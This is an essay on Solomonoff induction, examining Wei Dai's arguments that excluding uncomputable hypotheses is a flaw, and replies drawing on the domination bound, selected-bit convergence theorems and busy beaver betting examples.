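In 2012, Dai asked for a method of induction that, for any formal language, gives a positive probability to a device that decides all the truths of that language. Failing that, he wanted a principled reason to give such devices zero probability. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever set of languages Dai meant, no language in the set can define truth for all of them. This rules out the method if it must cover the language in which its own prior is defined. It doesn't settle whether giving the devices zero probability is reasonable, and Dai agreed only that Tarski's result on the undefinability of truth is a problem for more than Solomonoff induction.

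A commenter in the 2010 discussion objected that Dai had merely diagonalized, which can be done to any system of description and so gives no reason to prefer one system to another. The commenter added that at some point we have to forbid certain concepts in our descriptions. The objection is partly right, because diagonalization alone does not determine where to stop. But some systems cover more than others. A prior built on machines with a halting oracle dominates M, and M does not dominate it. Someone who stops at M gives up this wider coverage for a prior that is easier to approximate, and needs a reason to think that worthwhile.

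### Why stop at computable hypotheses?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, by the Church–Turing thesis, the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". The thesis holds that a computer program can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step. In support, they cite John von Neumann's remark that if you tell him precisely what a machine cannot do, he can always make a machine that does it. They admit that the remark is not quite correct mathematically and that infinity causes technical problems, but they think these problems usually don't arise in a finite universe.

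A thesis about what people can calculate does not by itself establish which laws nature follows. That nature is computable is a further claim, and it may well be true. But evidence for it would justify a high probability, and M treats it as certain. A commenter called skepsci suggested that if someone built a device like Dai's, we should redefine "computable" to include its output. That would be sensible for scientists, but it means replacing the prior after seeing the evidence, which a fixed prior was supposed to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky's defence in 2009 did not need nature to be computable, since he valued M for matching the predictions of every computable reasoner.

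Sterkenburg holds that nobody can justify a prior's assumptions "in any absolute sense". If so, restricting oneself to computable hypotheses is one more assumption, to be judged by how well it suits the problem. M would then not be the uniquely correct starting point. Dai's argument would also be much weaker, because leaving something out is not a fault in a prior that only expresses assumptions.

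Dai still treats the matter as open. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his list of problems he has tried to make clearer to others, includes Solomonoff induction among the philosophical ideas that have problems, but adds no new argument.

David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) retells the alien story with aliens known to be trustworthy and benevolent, and asks whether the restriction to computable universes is arbitrary. Matolcsi believes every formal prior he can think of has this problem, depends on a free choice of universal machine, and may have its predictions distorted by simulated worlds. He therefore gives up on defining probability through a formal prior. For everyday questions he keeps probabilities, meaning the odds at which he would bet, and for stranger ones he asks only which action to choose. He doesn't mind that M itself is uncomputable,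 since an ideal can be useful even if nobody can calculate it. But someone who accepts an uncomputable ideal has less reason to insist that every hypothesis it considers be computable.

One commenter replied to Matolcsi that the choice may hardly matter. They strongly suspected that, after updating on everything a person has observed, a natural machine without a halting oracle would give almost the same probabilities as one with a halting oracle or any stronger oracle in the arithmetical hierarchy. The commenter gave no proof, but the suspicion is reasonable for questions like tomorrow's weather, since nothing we have observed looks like the output of an oracle. The two priors would still disagree about a box like the one in Dai's story.

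## Can a computable reasoner do better than the Solomonoff prior?

Leaving uncomputable hypotheses out of M would do no harm if nobody could gain anything by believing in them. Yudkowsky suggested this on the day Dai posted his argument in 2009. He described M as an attempt to beat every computable way of predicting the universe, not an assumption that the universe is computable. Those ways include the reasoning of people who believe in halting oracles, provided a computer could in principle carry it out.

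The reply relies on the domination bound, which says that M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant on every sequence, even one that no program could generate. Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes two goals for a universal predictor, reliability and optimality. A reliable predictor converges on the truth in every computable environment, which doesn't help if nature is uncomputable. An optimal predictor does about as well as any computable method in every environment. Sterkenburg compares optimality to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which admitted that induction might fail but held that it would succeed wherever any method could.

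Suppose a bent coin's chance of landing heads is an uncomputable number, so M's mixture does not contain the true probabilities. Laplace's rule, which is computable and works for any bias, gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) after k heads in n tosses. M's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant, so M does well on the coin too. Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) makes the general point that M matches or beats any computable mixture of predictors, up to a constant, even in an uncomputable environment.

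Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat M at prediction, but wondered about a human who used uncomputable physics to extend their own mind. The bound would not cover such a person. Demski doubted that the bound was a reason to prefer M to other uncomputable priors, since some of them dominate M and so offer the same guarantee.

### Trusting the aliens' box

Suppose scientists ask the aliens' box about many programs and then run those programs to check. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* described a simple predictor for the results. If the box's answer is that a program never halts, the predictor gives it no chance of halting at any step. Otherwise, it gives the program a small chance of halting at each step. It also mixes in a fallback strategy in case the box is wrong. This requires only reading the box's answers, so the predictor is computable and has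 a positive weight in M.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves a stronger result. If a program can apply a rule in every case, either predicting the next bit or abstaining, and the rule's predictions are always right, then the probability M gives to the predicted bits approaches 1, however disorderly the other bits are. In the paper's example, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The theorem requires M to be rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Without this, M can fail to converge even on the copied bits. For the box, the rule is that no program the box calls endless will be seen to halt.

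Their proof depended on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could find no public version of it. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, they proved the convergence another way and gave the first bounds on its speed. They showed that if you square the probability M gives to the wrong bit each time the rule applies, the sum of these squares is finite. Their bound on the sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program, but only as a power of that length for rules that sort inputs into two classes within a fixed time limit.

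M can predict these test runs with little help from the box, because its mixture also contains a predictor that runs each program for as many steps as the scientists do. No program can always work out the box's answers. But a human believer cannot forecast them all either, so the probability the believer gives to the whole record of answers also shrinks towards zero.

### Is predicting like a believer the same as believing?

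Commenters on LessWrong disputed this in 2010. One argued that if human brains are computable and a human can become convinced that a box is an oracle, then so can an agent that uses M. Another answered that the agent would correctly predict what the human says while thinking the human is mistaken. The reply was that M makes no forecast apart from the weighted average of its predictors' forecasts, and that any predictor that assigned probability 1 to the box making a mistake loses all its weight when the box answers correctly.

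The reply is right about forecasts. Yudkowsky had argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) that a mind could not learn from observation alone that a light in the sky was flashing true answers to the halting problem. It would have to be built to trust the light. M's mixture contains predictors built that way, and they keep their weight as long as the light passes every check. But M gives probabilities only to sequences of observations. A believer also holds that the light is right about programs nobody will ever finish checking, and no component of M has to represent that claim. This matters in practice only if the belief can lead to better decisions, and Dai offered three examples meant to show that it can.

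### An adversary with a hypercomputer

The first example scores players by correct guesses instead of log loss. One player always guesses the bit M makes more probable, and the other always guesses 0. A being with a hypercomputer, a device that can compute things no ordinary computer can, works out the M player's guess each time and makes the next bit the opposite.

The M player never scores. The other player scores whenever the bit is 0, which happens infinitely often. After enough 1s in a row, M would assign a higher probability to another 1, and the adversary would then choose 0. A trivial program therefore beats M by a margin that grows without limit.

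Yudkowsky replied that the proper score is log loss and that he expected M's probabilities to approach 50%. The domination bound shows that he was right. M gives the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit per step, while a predictor that treats the sequence as fair coin tosses loses exactly 1. If the coin predictor has weight 2^(−10), M's extra loss over the whole game is at most 10 bits. Each time M gives the true bit a probability of 0.4 or less, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the coin predictor, so this can happen at most 31 times.

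The same bound implies that about half the bits must be 0s in the long run. If only 40% were, a predictor that always gave 1 a probability of 0.6 would lose about 0.97 bits per step, and M would fall behind it without limit, which the bound rules out. So the player who always guesses 0 is right about half the time and the M player is never right, even though no computable predictor beats M's log loss by more than a constant.

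Yudkowsky objected that the environment here is an adversary more intelligent than the player, which can make any decision process wrong every time. This is a fair defence of M against its rivals, since the same construction works against every deterministic guesser. But the example still shows that a bound on log loss does not carry over to payoffs when the environment is uncomputable. Dai pointed out that Hutter had also bounded the number of wrong guesses for computable environments.

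### Probabilities that one can define but not compute

Dai's second example uses the busy beaver function, BB. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer with a fixed number of internal states. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. One could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, and if it was still running, it would never stop.

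Suppose a person believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The bet's expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), which is more than 1 because BB always increases. If a bet on 1 pays at most 1, the person should bet on 0, and can know this without computing either number. Dai concluded that a computable reasoner may use an uncomputable probability distribution, as long as it can prove that one choice has a higher expected payoff than another.

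Yudkowsky asked whether Dai meant that inconsistent probabilities could lead to better decisions. Demski suggested calling the probabilities incompletely specified instead, since a reasoner can prove only some facts about them. Dai admitted that the reasoner would be unable to prove anything either way about some choices, and that he had no theory of what to do then.

M's mixture contains a predictor with exactly this person's belief, because any single whole number is computable. The 100-state machine that runs for BB(100) steps has an instruction table of under 2,000 bits, and a program that runs this machine and counts its steps will output BB(100). To get outside the mixture, the person would need uncomputable beliefs about an endless series of cases.

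### Betting on busy beaver numbers

Yudkowsky had asked for a more natural case than an adversary, and Dai's third example is a sequence that lists BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on in unary, with each number written as that many 1s followed by a 0. It starts with one 1, a 0, six 1s, a 0, 107 1s and a 0. The next run has BB(8) 1s, a number so large that expressing it would take something like Knuth's up-arrow notation.

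In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), whatever the next bit is. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. Betting on 0 is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of 0 is above 2^(−100).

A person who knows where the sequence comes from will always bet on 1, except perhaps in the first few runs. Betting on 0 throughout a run earns 1 at the end of it, while betting on 1 earns the length of the run divided by 2^100, which is vastly more from BB(8) onwards. The person also knows that no program can predict all the 0s, since such a program would compute BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on.

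Dai expected the M player to do worse. He estimated M's probability of a 0 at a given position as roughly 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that computes the position from the earlier run lengths. If the last run had length x, then positions such as 2x, 3x² + 4 and x^^^3 have very short programs. M would assign a probability above 2^(−100) to a 0 at each of these positions, so the M player would bet on 0 and win nothing. The run doesn't end at any of them, because for large n no program of under 100 bits can compute BB(2^(n+1)) from BB(2^n).

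Even on this estimate, the person would pull ahead extremely slowly. There are fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so the M player makes fewer than 2^100 bad bets in a run and loses 2^(−100) on each. Its total loss is less than one unit per run, and the runs have busy beaver lengths. But if the M player made even one such bet in every run, the gap would eventually exceed any limit.

Nobody in the thread answered this example, but it has a weakness: the estimate treats each run as a new problem. M is a mixture of predictors for the whole sequence, and a predictor that always predicts the next run will be twice as long as the last loses weight each time it is wrong. A predictor that makes this prediction only in the nth run must specify n, which takes more bits as n grows.

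The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues makes this precise. One rule is that after a run of length x, the next run will be longer than x^^^4. This rule holds from some point on, because for large n a machine with 2^(n+1) states can produce BB(2^n) and then apply any fixed computable function to it. The rule predicts a 1 at every position on Dai's list. M's probability of a 0 at those positions therefore approaches zero, so it can exceed 2^(−100) only finitely many times. After that, the M player bets on 1 there, just as the person does.

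So Dai's list of positions does not show that the gap grows without limit. Other positions might, if the rule for choosing them is a program that sometimes runs forever without giving an answer. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for such rules but left the question open.

Dai also proposed a sequence with shorter runs, to address the possible objection that the losses are too rare to matter. Each run length is the smallest integer that no program of 100 bits or fewer can output from the earlier lengths. There are fewer than 2^101 such programs, so no run is longer than 2^101. At a billion rounds per second, a run of that length would still take about 80 trillion years. Dai did not work out the two players' winnings for this version.

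### Approximations, and whether they are "good enough"

A real system would have to approximate M, for instance by giving up on each program after a fixed number of steps, which weakens Yudkowsky's reply. By Putnam's argument, some computable sequence always continues with the bit to which the approximation gives the lower probability. A second approximation may include a program for that sequence and come to predict it almost perfectly. The two would then disagree forever, because the second might give the next bit a probability of 0.99 while the first would never give it more than 0.5. As Sterkenburg notes, two approximations need not converge on the same predictions even when the data come from a computable source. No approximation has M's guarantee of staying within a constant of every computable predictor.

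Sterkenburg also argues that aiming to approximate M gives almost no guidance. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and cut-off.

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asked whether Solomonoff induction is still "good enough" for practical purposes, meaning that an AI programmed to approximate it would do as well as any other agent we might build. A later commenter was optimistic, by analogy with the search for busy beavers, where most small Turing machines either clearly halt or clearly run forever and hard cases are rare. The commenter guessed that most approximations above a certain capacity will likewise do fine on the great majority of problems, though each will have some that are too hard for it.

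That guess is plausible, but whether it holds depends on which problems an agent meets, and an adversary would choose the hard ones. The bounds Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved in October 2026 apply to M, not to its approximations. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask what a particular learning method assumes and whether those assumptions suit its data. If he is right, Dai's question has no single answer, because only some approximations of M will be good enough for a given purpose.
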